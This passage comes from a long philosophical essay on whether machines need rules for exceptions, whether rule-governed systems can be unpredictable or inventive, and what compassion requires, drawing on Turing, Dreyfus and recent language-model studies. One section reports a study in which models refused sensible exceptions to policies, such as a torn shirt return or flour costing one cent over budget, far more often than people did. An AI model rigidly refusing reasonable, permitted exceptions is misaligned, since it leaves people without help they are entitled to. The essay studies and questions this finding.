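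Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the experimenters had produced the childlike sequence themselves, by training the network on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, before adding 410 others, most of them regular. They also argued that the network had not learned the past tense very well. They estimated that it preferred the correct form for only about 67 per cent of English verbs, according to *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), by Kirov and Cotterell. It turned "eat" into "ated", a blend that children produce only if they mistake "ate" for the present tense. It also turned "ping" into "pang". The small network above would likewise fail to add "-ed" to "ping" if the verb had no feature of its own.

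Pinker and Prince proposed that people use two systems to form the past tense. One applies an explicit rule to regular verbs. The other stores irregular past tenses in memory and occasionally extends them by analogy to similar verbs.

Kirov and Cotterell tested a newer type of network, in which one part reads the verb's sounds in order and another produces the past tense one sound at a time. They found that most of the 1988 criticisms no longer applied. Their network seemed to avoid errors like "ated" and "pang", and it did better than a non-neural program based on Pinker and Prince's approach. *Are we there yet?* (2019) accepts that modern networks overcome many of the old criticisms but disputes Kirov and Cotterell's claim that their network treats invented verbs as people do.

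That disagreement is about how well networks describe human speakers. Even if Pinker and Prince are entirely right about children, a network could still learn "went" without a rule, so the newer networks count against the claim that a machine needs a new rule for every exception.

### Rules or analogies in a language model

It is harder to discover what a trained network is doing. When a language model correctly adds "-ed" to a new verb, it may be applying a rule it has extracted or relying on the verb's resemblance to others in its training data. Both methods give the same answer for regular words, so testing those words can't reveal which one the model uses. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore examined a less regular part of English in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*.

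Hofmann and colleagues studied the endings "-ity" and "-ness", which turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers made up 50 adjectives for each of these four adjective endings, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their nouns occurred in the training text of a language model called GPT-J. They then used twelve prompts to measure whether the model gave a higher probability to the noun in "-ity" or the one in "-ness".

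For comparison, they trained two much simpler programs on real adjectives and nouns from the same text. One extracts rules and applies the most reliable one that fits a new word. The other stores all the examples and chooses the ending whose examples most resemble the new word. Although most verbs add "-ed", people often judge "splang" to be the past tense of the invented verb "spling". Programs of the second kind can explain this because "spling" sounds like "sing" and "ring", whose past tenses are "sang" and "rang".

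The two programs can give different answers for the invented word "pepulative". The rule program applies a rule that adds "-ity" to adjectives ending in "-tive", so it chooses "pepulativity". But "pepulative" closely resembles "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text while "manipulativity" occurs only 26 times. If the analogy program counts every occurrence, it chooses "pepulativeness", as GPT-J did.

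Both programs matched GPT-J equally well on the regular endings, agreeing with 89.3 per cent of its choices for "-able" and 99.7 per cent for "-ish". On the variable endings, the version of the analogy program that counted every occurrence of a word did best, agreeing with 68.8 per cent of GPT-J's choices for "-ive" and 70.3 per cent for "-ous". The better version of the rule program agreed with 66.2 and 65.7 per cent. The analogy program's advantage was modest, and for "-ive" it was not statistically significant.

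In a second test, Hofmann and colleagues looked for memories of individual words. If GPT-J formed "selfishness" by applying a rule, it shouldn't matter how often that noun had appeared in training. They compared nouns that occurred at most ten times with nouns that occurred more than a hundred times. For all ten endings they examined and with every prompt, GPT-J preferred the correct form more strongly when the noun was common. They concluded that it handled none of these endings by rule.

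This is good evidence against a rule that ignores individual words, but it doesn't exclude every mixture of rule and memory. In the small network above, the first weight works much like a general rule because it makes every unfamiliar verb regular. But after training, "walk" scores 2 and an unfamiliar verb scores only 1, because "walk" has also acquired its own weight. A network with a rule-like weight can therefore still score the regular form higher for a familiar word. Asking whether such a network uses a rule or analogy may be too simple, since its weights do some of both.

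Frequency has a similar effect in real languages. In the 2024 preprint of their study, Hofmann and colleagues point out that common verbs such as "say", "take" and "come" have kept their irregular past tenses, while rarer verbs such as "writhe", "flay" and "spew" have become regular. People hear "took" often enough to remember it, but they tend to replace irregular forms they seldom hear with ones that resemble other verbs.

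The study also found that language models learn exceptions differently from people. Twenty-two English speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives. GPT-J matched the majority choice for 63 per cent of the "-ive" words and 50 per cent of the "-ous" words. The later and much larger GPT-4 matched it for only 44 and 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. A version of the analogy program that counted each different word once, however often it occurred, did best, with 76 and 64 per cent. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, whereas very common words influence language models too much. In *Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert* (Ravindran, 2025), one of the researchers said that this failure to build a humanlike mental dictionary probably helps to explain why language models need so much training data.

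*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with simpler words, in which six models and 160 people gave the plurals of invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models did about as well as people and were more accurate in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. Pantelidou and colleagues attribute the difference between languages to the amount of text available in each, which they estimated from its number of speakers. However, English and Spanish also have the simplest grammar of the four by their measure, so the predictions from text and from grammar differ only on whether accuracy should be lowest in Catalan or Greek.

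Pantelidou and colleagues made the nouns, such as "bocket", "mucumber" and "rospital", by changing the first consonant of real words. A model could therefore form "rospitals" by analogy with "hospitals" as easily as by rule. The experiment confirms that models can handle unfamiliar words, but it can't show how they do it.

### Birds, flour and torn shirts

Forming words is a narrow skill, and the sceptics were mainly concerned with common sense. Some recent tests come closer to their examples. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on *generics*, which are general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". If Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to infer from this generic that Tweety flies, but not if Tweety is a penguin.

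On fifteen patterns of inference about which experts agree, two of the best models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, answered 96.5 and 93.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Seven of the 28 models performed at about chance, and three did much worse. Results were similar when invented words replaced familiar ones, as in "Zarpies live in the ocean", so the models were not just recalling facts about birds.

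But many of the models didn't distinguish a reasonable inference from a certain one. If cats are cute and Chuck is a cat, we can reasonably infer that Chuck is cute, but we can't deduce it, because Chuck may be an exception. On average, the 28 models were right about the reasonable inference 80.5 per cent of the time, but right about the deduction only 25.1 per cent of the time. They may have read "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute", or some may just have tended to answer yes. Either way, a model can draw sensible conclusions from a generic without reliably recognising that it has exceptions.

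Reasoning step by step often lowered accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75 per cent, the average drop was 11 percentage points, though two versions of GPT-4o improved. In some of their written reasoning, models treated a single exception as refuting the generic. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense that includes more recent models, longer reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations but hurt on some questions about simple physics and the scope of a phrase. The drops in accuracy recall Dreyfus's view that experts perform worse when they go back to following explicit rules.

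DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested exceptions in conduct by giving 303 people and thirteen language models six situations in which a policy gave an awkward result. They varied how far each case departed from the policy. In one situation, a company accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, but a customer's shirt arrived torn. Of the people, 72.7 per cent would have accepted the return. One wrote, "If it wasn't their fault, they shouldn't be held financially responsible". In another, a friend has asked for flour for a birthday cake and said not to spend more than ten dollars, but the flour costs $10.01. In this case, 92.3 per cent of people would have bought it. In a third, 83.3 per cent would have driven through a red light to help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead.

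The models usually refused to make an exception. Six situations, each with ten degrees of departure from the policy, gave 60 cases to compare. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. People also considered how large the departure was. Most approved a delivery a hundredth of a mile outside the permitted area, but 90.6 per cent refused one fifteen miles outside it. The models usually refused both. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, it still declined to buy the flour, partly because the extra cent might upset the friend.

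These results could reflect the rigidity that sceptics predicted, or the way companies train models to follow the instructions of the businesses that use them. A shop may not want its software to decide which policies to ignore, so a model that refuses the torn shirt may recognise the exception and still give the policy priority. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently. The majority is not always right either, since the friend may have had only ten dollars.

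The results of further training bear more directly on the sceptics' claim. Telling models to apply an ethical theory had hardly any effect, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then trained some of the models on human answers. Training on people's explanations made the models' decisions much more like human ones, and worked better than training on yes-or-no answers alone. As few as fifty explanations were enough for OpenAI's models, and the effect carried over to situations unrelated to the one they were trained on.

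The explanations may have contained rules, such as "customers should not pay for damage that wasn't their fault", and this may be why they worked better than answers alone. But a rule about torn shirts does not determine whether to spend an extra cent on flour. The models became more willing to make exceptions in new situations even though nobody gave them a separate rule for each one.

### Dreyfus on neural networks

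By 1988 the researchers Dreyfus had criticised were losing confidence in rules, so he was no longer arguing mainly against them. He and his brother welcomed the revival of neural networks. They suggested that attempts to write down common sense had failed because it may be a skill rather than a body of knowledge. A child who plays with water and sand every day for years may learn how liquids and solids typically behave, and how to respond to them, without learning any theory of physics. If a network could learn this way, the brothers thought, it might show that Heidegger and Wittgenstein were right that people act intelligently without a theory of the world.

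Dreyfus and Dreyfus denied that a trained network must contain hidden rules about familiar features. Geoffrey Hinton had trained a network on family relationships, and a few of its units seemed to respond to features people would notice, such as a person's generation, but most units could not be interpreted this way. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted that someone could always invent a name for whatever pattern a unit detected. But teaching the network one more association could change what some units detected, so the named features would not amount to a stable theory of the subject.

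Their main doubt was about generalisation. A network that has learned from examples should respond in the same way to new cases of the same type, but it is unclear what counts as the same type. If a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer will say that it has failed to generalise. One could equally say that it has been using a different definition of the type all along. Wittgenstein's pupil, who continued the series with 1004 and 1008, could have defended himself in the same way.

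Designers can avoid some unwanted answers by restricting what a network can learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the network would then show only the intelligence its designer had built in for one context. They suspected that a network would share people's sense of what is appropriate only if it also shared their needs, emotions and vulnerable bodies, and perhaps the structure of their brains. They thought neural networks deserved a chance but warned that the approach might fail.

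Language models have made the second half of this view harder to defend. They have no bodies that can go hungry or get hurt, but they generalise sensibly over a far wider range of subjects than any network of 1988, and nobody restricted them to one context. Their training text contains a vast number of human judgements about what resembles what, which may supply much of the shared sense that Dreyfus thought would require a human life. The fifty explanations are a small example of how text can convey some of that sense. His question about what counts as the same type was still a good one, because GPT-4's choices for "-ive" and "-ous" adjectives are consistent with its training text but differ from the generalisation most people make.

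### What remains of the claim

The training program follows a rule when it subtracts a verb's features from the weights, but this does not show that machines need a rule for every exception. The rule was there before training began, is the same for every verb, and does not mention "go". It is part of the fixed procedure that Turing compared to a constitution.

The sceptic could say instead that the trained network has gained a rule, because "it doesn't add -ed to go" now describes what it does. That description is a law of behaviour, and a child who stops saying "goed" gains one too. Anything that learns an exception must then behave differently in the exceptional case, so the claim is true in this sense but is no objection to machines.

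The claim is more interesting if it is about precepts. It is then true of a machine that relies only on stored statements, because such a machine needs a new statement for each exception it can't derive from the statements it already has. Most of the machines that Dreyfus criticised in 1972 were of this kind. The claim is not true of a network that learns from examples and corrections.

A weaker claim does apply to networks. Examples alone never settle how a learner should treat the next case, and a network may extend them in a way no person would. People misjudge exceptions too, but they can usually predict each other's mistakes better than a network's. A model that has learned to spend an extra cent on the flour might also spend an extra ten dollars, and its trainers would have to test it to find out.

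## Whether a rule-governed system can be unpredictable

If trainers have to test a language model to find out what it will do, it is already unpredictable to them in an ordinary sense. A sceptic may answer that this only shows how little the trainers know. The computer carries out instructions, so someone who knew the weights, the conversation so far and any random numbers could work out every word in advance. Whether this makes the model predictable depends on what "unpredictable" means. It can mean at least four things:

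- An event is *undetermined* if the past and the laws of nature leave open whether it will happen. On the usual reading of quantum physics, the moment when a radium atom decays is undetermined.
- An event is *unforeseeable* if it is determined but nobody can work it out in time. The weather on a given day next year is probably an example.
- A series of events is *random* if it has no pattern that would help anyone guess the next one, like the throws of a fair die.
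- An act is *inventive* if nobody expected it but people can see the sense of it afterwards, like the last line of a good joke.

Something can be unpredictable in one of these ways but not the others. Mathematics fixes every digit of pi, but the digits look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them. The behaviour of a broken lift that stops at floors nobody asked for is hard to predict, but it isn't inventive.

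### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace stated the sceptic's view in 1843, in notes to her translation of an article about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he designed but never finished. Turing quotes her as writing that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But in the same notes she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a suitable form.

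Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written in 1949 that Lovelace's remark left open whether someone could build a machine that would "think for itself". Turing thought she simply had no evidence that the Engine could originate anything. He added that perhaps it could have, because with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including any that can originate something.

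Others turned the remark into the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their original work had not grown from a seed planted by their teachers. He preferred to discuss the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, because machines often surprised him. For example, he might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget that this was an assumption, and be surprised by the result.

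Turing's reply that machines surprise him is weak, since a man can also be surprised by a cupboard door he forgot he had left open. Turing expected his critic to say that the surprise came from a "creative mental act" of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act when it comes from a man or a book. He was right that the observer's part in the surprise does not settle who deserves the credit, since a comedian deserves some credit for a joke even though the audience has to see the point. But the surprise doesn't settle it either, because the cupboard door deserves no credit, and the answer depends on how the surprising thing came about.

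Turing also thought that philosophers and mathematicians were prone to the fallacy of assuming that as soon as a fact comes before the mind, all its consequences do too. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, yet people have spent centuries discovering what follows from them. A machine that only works out consequences may therefore still reveal something its makers didn't know. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, Turing said that if a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than claim that the behaviour was implicit in the program and so all the credit belonged to the programmers.

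AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is a better example than Turing's voltages. In 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it put a stone where professionals would hardly ever put one at that stage, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. DeepMind reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. Its programmers could not have specifically programmed it to make that move, because none of them played Go nearly well enough to think of it. The move was inventive, although the program had reached it by calculation. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from playing against itself, much as Lee had learned from other people's games and from practice.

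### Determined but unforeseeable

Turing's small program at Manchester answered one sixteen-figure number with another. The program determined every reply, but an observer could not foresee the replies without finding the rule behind them. Trying all of the roughly 10¹⁶ possible numbers, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years. Anyone who had the program, however, could get the reply to a new number by running it.

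Even having the program is not always enough. Turing mentions his own earlier proof that there are questions about machines that no given machine can answer correctly. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Suppose that somebody writes a forecasting program which, given any program, correctly reports whether that program will print "yes" or "no".
2. Somebody else can then write a contrary program, which runs the forecasting program on the contrary program itself and prints the opposite of the forecast.
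3. If the forecast is "yes", the contrary program prints "no". If the forecast is "no", it prints "yes". Either way, the forecast is wrong.
4. The forecasting program can't avoid this by running the contrary program to see what happens, because the contrary program will start the forecasting program again, and neither will ever finish.

So no forecasting program gets every case right. A child who is told that he will eat his peas can leave them for much the same reason. Both the child and the contrary program can defeat the forecast even if their behavior is fully determined.

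A forecaster may also know the rule but not the exact starting point. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace held that someone with a complete description of the universe at one moment could predict everything that followed. Turing pointed out that this description would have to be extremely precise, because moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

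A very simple rule has the same property. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and replace it with 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943, then about 0.0225. Every step is determined, but a small error in the starting number soon ruins the forecast. To see why, write x as sin²θ for some angle θ. Then:

4x(1−x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = (2 sin θ cos θ)² = sin²(2θ)

Each step doubles the angle, and so doubles any small error in it. The error in x grows faster at some steps and shrinks at others, but on average it doubles too. After 33 steps it will have grown by a factor of about 2³³, or 8.6 billion, so an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ will be about 0.86. Since x must lie between 0 and 1, the forecast is by then no better than a guess. Mathematicians call this behaviour *chaos*. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about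 ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Turing thought that digital computers escape this problem because their states are clearly separate. If a signal is slightly too weak, the computer still treats it as the same digit, so the error disappears. But one changed digit in a stored number can make a large difference later, as when a computer repeatedly calculates 4x(1−x). Similarly, a different word early in a language model's reply affects all the later ones, and the rest of the reply may be very different. Unlike a weather forecaster, an engineer can copy the computer's exact state and find out what it will do, though usually by letting the copy produce the reply.

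### Dice and temperature

A computer can also have a source of randomness. Turing described a machine with instructions such as "Throw the die and put the resulting number into store 1000". He noted that people sometimes said such a machine had free will, though he would not have used the phrase himself. He added that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of pi looks much the same.

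Turing returned to the subject in his 1951 talk. Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer is completely determined. Turing saw two ways to reconcile these facts. Free will may be an illusion, or people may really have it even though nothing in their behaviour shows it. In the second case, a machine that imitated them perfectly would still be a sham. He did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities, but he said that either way, a machine that imitated a brain would have to seem to have free will. Its builders could achieve this with a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but they wouldn't need either, because a deterministic machine can seem random to people who don't know how it works.

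Language models usually have something like a roulette wheel. The model calculates a score for each possible next word, and the program turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature:

probability of a word = e^(its score / T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score / T) over all the words)

Here T is the temperature and e is about 2.718. Suppose the text so far is "She opened the door and saw a", and only three words can follow: "man" with a score of 2, "dog" with 1 and "piano" with 0. At temperature 1, the three powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, totaling 11.11. The probability of "man" is therefore 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 0.67.

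| Temperature | man | dog | piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks "man" every time. The random numbers normally come from another deterministic program, so if engineers start it from the same number and repeat the arithmetic exactly, they get the same reply. They could make the reply undetermined by taking the random numbers from the decay of radium instead, but nobody reading the reply could tell which source they had used.

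Raising the temperature puts a piano behind the door more often, but it doesn't supply a reason for the piano to be there. Randomness can still help a machine to be inventive if something else selects from what it turns up. Turing recommended a random element for learning machines, because a machine that tries possibilities in order may have to get through a very long stretch of failures first. He noted that evolution searches at random too. (His own example does not favour random search. He wanted a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only one is 81, which a search upwards from 51 finds on the 31st try, while choosing at random takes 149 tries on average.)

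### Oak, river and serendipity

A language model can choose among many thousands of words, but its answers are often rather predictable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied over 70 models, using 100 open-ended requests and asking for 50 answers to each. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and measured how similar the lists were. A similarity of 1 would mean that two lists pointed in exactly the same direction, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For the 25 models reported in detail, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, even at temperature 1. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from one company produced the same motto for a web page about success, "Empower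 Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers look more alarming than they should. Answers to the same request share a subject and usually a style, even when they express different ideas. For example, one metaphor may compare time to a river and another to a thief. They found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Some of the sameness is still real, because the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

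They also pointed out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. They tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received. In their own sample of 750 metaphors from fifteen models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. That is a very old human metaphor, so without a human sample the figure doesn't show that the models are less varied than people.

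In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided measures of similarity by asking for single words. He or she gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", normally eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees, and in 28 categories one word made up at least 80 per cent of the answers. When the request was just "Pick a word", 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". Asking for something unusual didn't add much variety. In an earlier round with 44 models, 44 per cent of the "unusual" fruits were durians and 34 per cent were rambutans.

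For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who listed examples in a survey around 2004. On average, the most popular answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers but only 36 per cent of the students' first answers. Only 31 per cent of students began with "oak". The comparison is rough, because the students were making lists and the models gave one word. The students' answers were less varied than the models' when naming a country. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, which the models named only twice in 820 answers.

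Better-matched experiments had similar results. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave 22 models and 102 people the same creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a fork. Individually, the models' answers were at least as original as the people's, but they were much more alike. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that maths problems written by six models were 41 to 112 per cent more similar to one another than problems written by people were.

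It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the distance (1 minus similarity) between answers from different companies' models. The distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models were asked for unusual uses for objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the requests from the 2025 study. They call the analysis preliminary. Parikh found no general trend after separating small models from large ones. Successive GPT and Gemini models had become more conventional, but some recent Claude models had become less so.

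Training explains much of the sameness, rather than rule-following itself. Parikh tested an open model called OLMo at successive stages of its training. It gave the census's most popular answer 23 per cent of the time before it learned to converse, and 54 per cent of the time after training on example conversations. It picked "serendipity" in none of 199 tries before this training and in 27 of 198 afterwards. Some of the change came from learning to answer questions at all, and the earlier version already tended to rank the popular answers highly. But both versions ran by executing instructions, so that can't explain why the later one was so much more uniform.

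The census also shows that an unusual answer need not be random. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs. Most other models gave different answers, but anyone who had asked Claude Fable 5 before could have predicted what it would say. By contrast, WizardLM-2 gave many uncommon answers at temperature 1 but was the most conventional of all the models at temperature 0.

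### How predictable people are

People are also fairly predictable. In 2010 the physicist Chaoming Song and colleagues analysed three months of phone records from 50,000 people and calculated that a perfect method could predict an average person's location, to the nearest phone mast, about 93 per cent of the time. This is an upper limit based on how regular people's movements are, not the measured accuracy of a forecast, and knowing where people are does little to predict what they will say. The figure was much the same for people who travelled widely as for those who stayed near home.

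People find it hard to be unpredictable even when they try. The psychologist Willem Wagenaar reviewed experiments in 1972 and found that people who try to write a random series usually switch between the possibilities too often. A hundred real coin tosses have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one run of five heads or five tails. A person who invents the tosses tends to break off a run sooner, because a long one doesn't look random.

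In the 1950s two engineers at Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, built machines to exploit this weakness. The player chose one of two options, and the machine tried to guess which. Shannon's machine recorded whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed his choice between them. If he had reacted the same way the last two times this situation arose, the machine guessed that he would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Hagelbarger's machine, which worked similarly, won about 53 per cent of nearly 10,000 rounds against colleagues and visitors, far too many to be luck. The players could have held it to about half by tossing a coin to make their choices.

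Language models have inherited this weakness. In 2024 Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg asked models to make up series of coin tosses and found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed most of the human biases, often more strongly than people do. The computer running the model can easily produce a more random series, but the model has to use a random-number program to get it.

### Pat's flame

In Hofstadter's dialogue, Pat says that the flame inside people is "wavering, uncertain", but also creative. Sandy answers that the lights on a computer's console flicker in chaotic, flamelike patterns too. This would be a good answer if Pat meant only that people are unpredictable, since an onlooker can't follow the program that switches the lights. But Pat must mean something more, because air currents also make a candle flicker unpredictably, and nobody thinks a candle has a mind. Pat can't mean randomness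 either, because a roulette wheel is more random than any person and has no flame in Pat's sense.

Pat might mean that people are undetermined. Requiring this would be risky, because nobody knows whether it is true. If the past and the laws of nature fix everything a person does, people fail the requirement just as machines do. In his 1951 talk, Turing mentioned the astronomer Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum physics makes it impossible, even in theory, to predict what a brain will do. But if the flame requires only undetermined events in the brain, an engineer can supply a computer with similar events by connecting it to a piece of radium, which decays at random.

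A sceptic could reply that a free choice is neither determined nor random. On this view, a woman who chooses to help a stranger does so for a reason, but she could have walked on even with exactly the same past. Some philosophers believe that people have this power. But unpredictable behaviour is no evidence of it, since a determined machine can be just as hard to predict. The sceptic would also have to explain why no machine could have the power. Other philosophers, called compatibilists, think the woman chooses freely if she acts on her own reasons and nobody forces her, even if her choice was determined. By that standard, being determined doesn't prevent people or machines from choosing freely, although a machine would still need reasons of its own.

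Pat's word "creative" suggests that the flame is mainly inventiveness. Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, describes something similar as a person's character, which produces responses that are "neither random nor predictable". Cochinescu offers no data, but the description fits a friend who says something nobody would have guessed but that is just like her. It also fits Pat's joke that military missiles will become less predictable as they become more intelligent, until some decide they are pacifists and go home. Those missiles would have a reason for turning round, unlike a missile that did so because of a loose wire, which would be equally hard to foresee.

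AlphaGo's move shows that a machine governed by rules can be inventive, at least in Go. Conversational models' answers to creativity tests are individually original enough, but a reader who has seen several will find the next one less surprising. The difference may lie partly in the training. AlphaGo's training rewarded whatever won, including moves that no professional would have played. A conversation has no final score, so a model learns largely from examples of good answers and from people's ratings. Neither gives it much reason to choose a less common answer, such as a tree other than an oak when asked to name one.

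## What compassion and love require, and what machines show

A machine could be as inventive at comforting people as AlphaGo was at Go and still not care about any of them. Many sceptics mean this when they say a machine will never love. More loving behaviour would not change their minds, because they value such behaviour as a sign of caring.

### Sonnets and sweethearts

In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a public lecture, the Lister Oration, on minds and machines. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by a chance arrangement of symbols, and know that it had written it. He did not believe any mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused, be warmed by flattery or be charmed by sex. Turing told *The Times* that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair, because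 "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine".

In *Machines will think*, Gonçalves (2020) argues that the imitation game came out of the controversy that followed, in which Jefferson was one of Turing's main opponents. Jefferson also feared that the idea of thinking machines would erode religious belief and suit certain political dogmas. Those fears might be reasons to dislike the idea, but they are not evidence against it.

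The word "because" in Jefferson's demand means that no sonnet could meet it just by being good, since he also cared about what had caused the sonnet. The American philosopher William James had made a similar point about love in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909). He imagined an "automatic sweetheart", a body without a soul that laughs, talks, blushes and nurses us exactly as a loving woman would. James thought nobody would regard her as a full equivalent, because "our egoism craves above all things inward sympathy and recognition, love and admiration", and people value loving treatment mainly as an expression of these.

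James was probably right about what most people want. But he stipulated that the sweetheart had no inner life, and someone who met a real machine that behaved like her would still have to find out whether it had one.

The philosopher Paul Ziff thought we could know in advance that robots have no feelings. In "The Feelings of Robots" (1959) he argued that only living creatures can literally have feelings, and that robots are mechanisms, which can break down but can't die. He also argued that builders could program one robot to act tired after lifting a feather and another to act fresh after lifting a ton, so a robot's tired behaviour is evidence of what its builders chose, not of how it feels. For the same reason, he thought, a robot could no more mean what it said than a gramophone record could. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defended the first argument, claiming that defenders of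 conscious machines overlook how much the psychological significance of behaviour depends on the biological nature of whatever is behaving.

### Adam, Eve and the polite convention

J. J. C. Smart replied to Ziff in the same year. He argued that if the Book of Genesis were literally true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts, because God made them, but we would not conclude that they had no feelings. Smart also mentioned the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of a machine that builds copies of itself. If the copies varied a little, such machines might evolve, and it would be hard to say whether they were alive.

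Ziff could answer that Adam was alive, whoever made him. The story therefore refutes the claim that no artefact can feel, but not the claim that only living things can feel. The self-copying machine is a harder objection for him to answer. If "living" means being made of cells, he has not explained why feelings need cells. If it means growing, repairing oneself and reproducing, a machine might do all three.

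Ziff's programming argument fits a robot whose builders choose each of its responses. Nobody chose a language model's responses individually, but its words alone are still weak evidence of how it feels, as with toothache.

Turing had already replied to Jefferson in 1950. He wrote that, on the most extreme version of Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Each of two people would then believe that he thinks and the other does not. Instead of arguing about this forever, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

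Turing did not believe that Jefferson wanted to go so far, and suggested that he would accept an oral examination instead. In Turing's example, an examiner asks a witness whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the witness's sonnet. The witness says that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine that answered like this "an easy contrivance", a phrase that better fits a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

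Today's language models can hold this kind of conversation easily, and they are not recordings. But the examination mainly tests Jefferson's second demand, that the machine should know what it has written. Someone who had never felt anything when reading a poem might pass by learning what other people say about poems. The examiner never asks whether emotion had anything to do with the writing, and if he did, the witness could say yes even if it were untrue.

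The polite convention is open to a similar complaint, since people are built alike and so have better reasons than politeness to believe that others feel. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) denies that this physical likeness matters much. It imagines a humanlike machine called Harry and claims that the evidence for his experiences is at first sight as strong as our evidence for one another's. A child who knows no biology is as justified as an adult, or very nearly so, in thinking that other people have feelings. We would apparently reason in the same way about humanlike creatures on a videotape, even if they might come from another planet.

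This is persuasive about where the belief starts, but what we learn about a machine's insides can weaken or strengthen the evidence from its behaviour. A child who tries to comfort a crying doll, for example, usually stops after finding the loudspeaker inside, and is right to stop. Researchers therefore have good reason to look inside machines.

Turing granted that there is some mystery about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before answering his question about thinking. The mystery is harder to set aside for compassion and love, because feeling may be part of what these words mean. Both also involve several other things, some easier to check than feeling.

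### The parts of compassion

A compassionate person does at least three things:

- She notices that someone is suffering.
- She is moved by it.
- She acts for the sufferer's sake.

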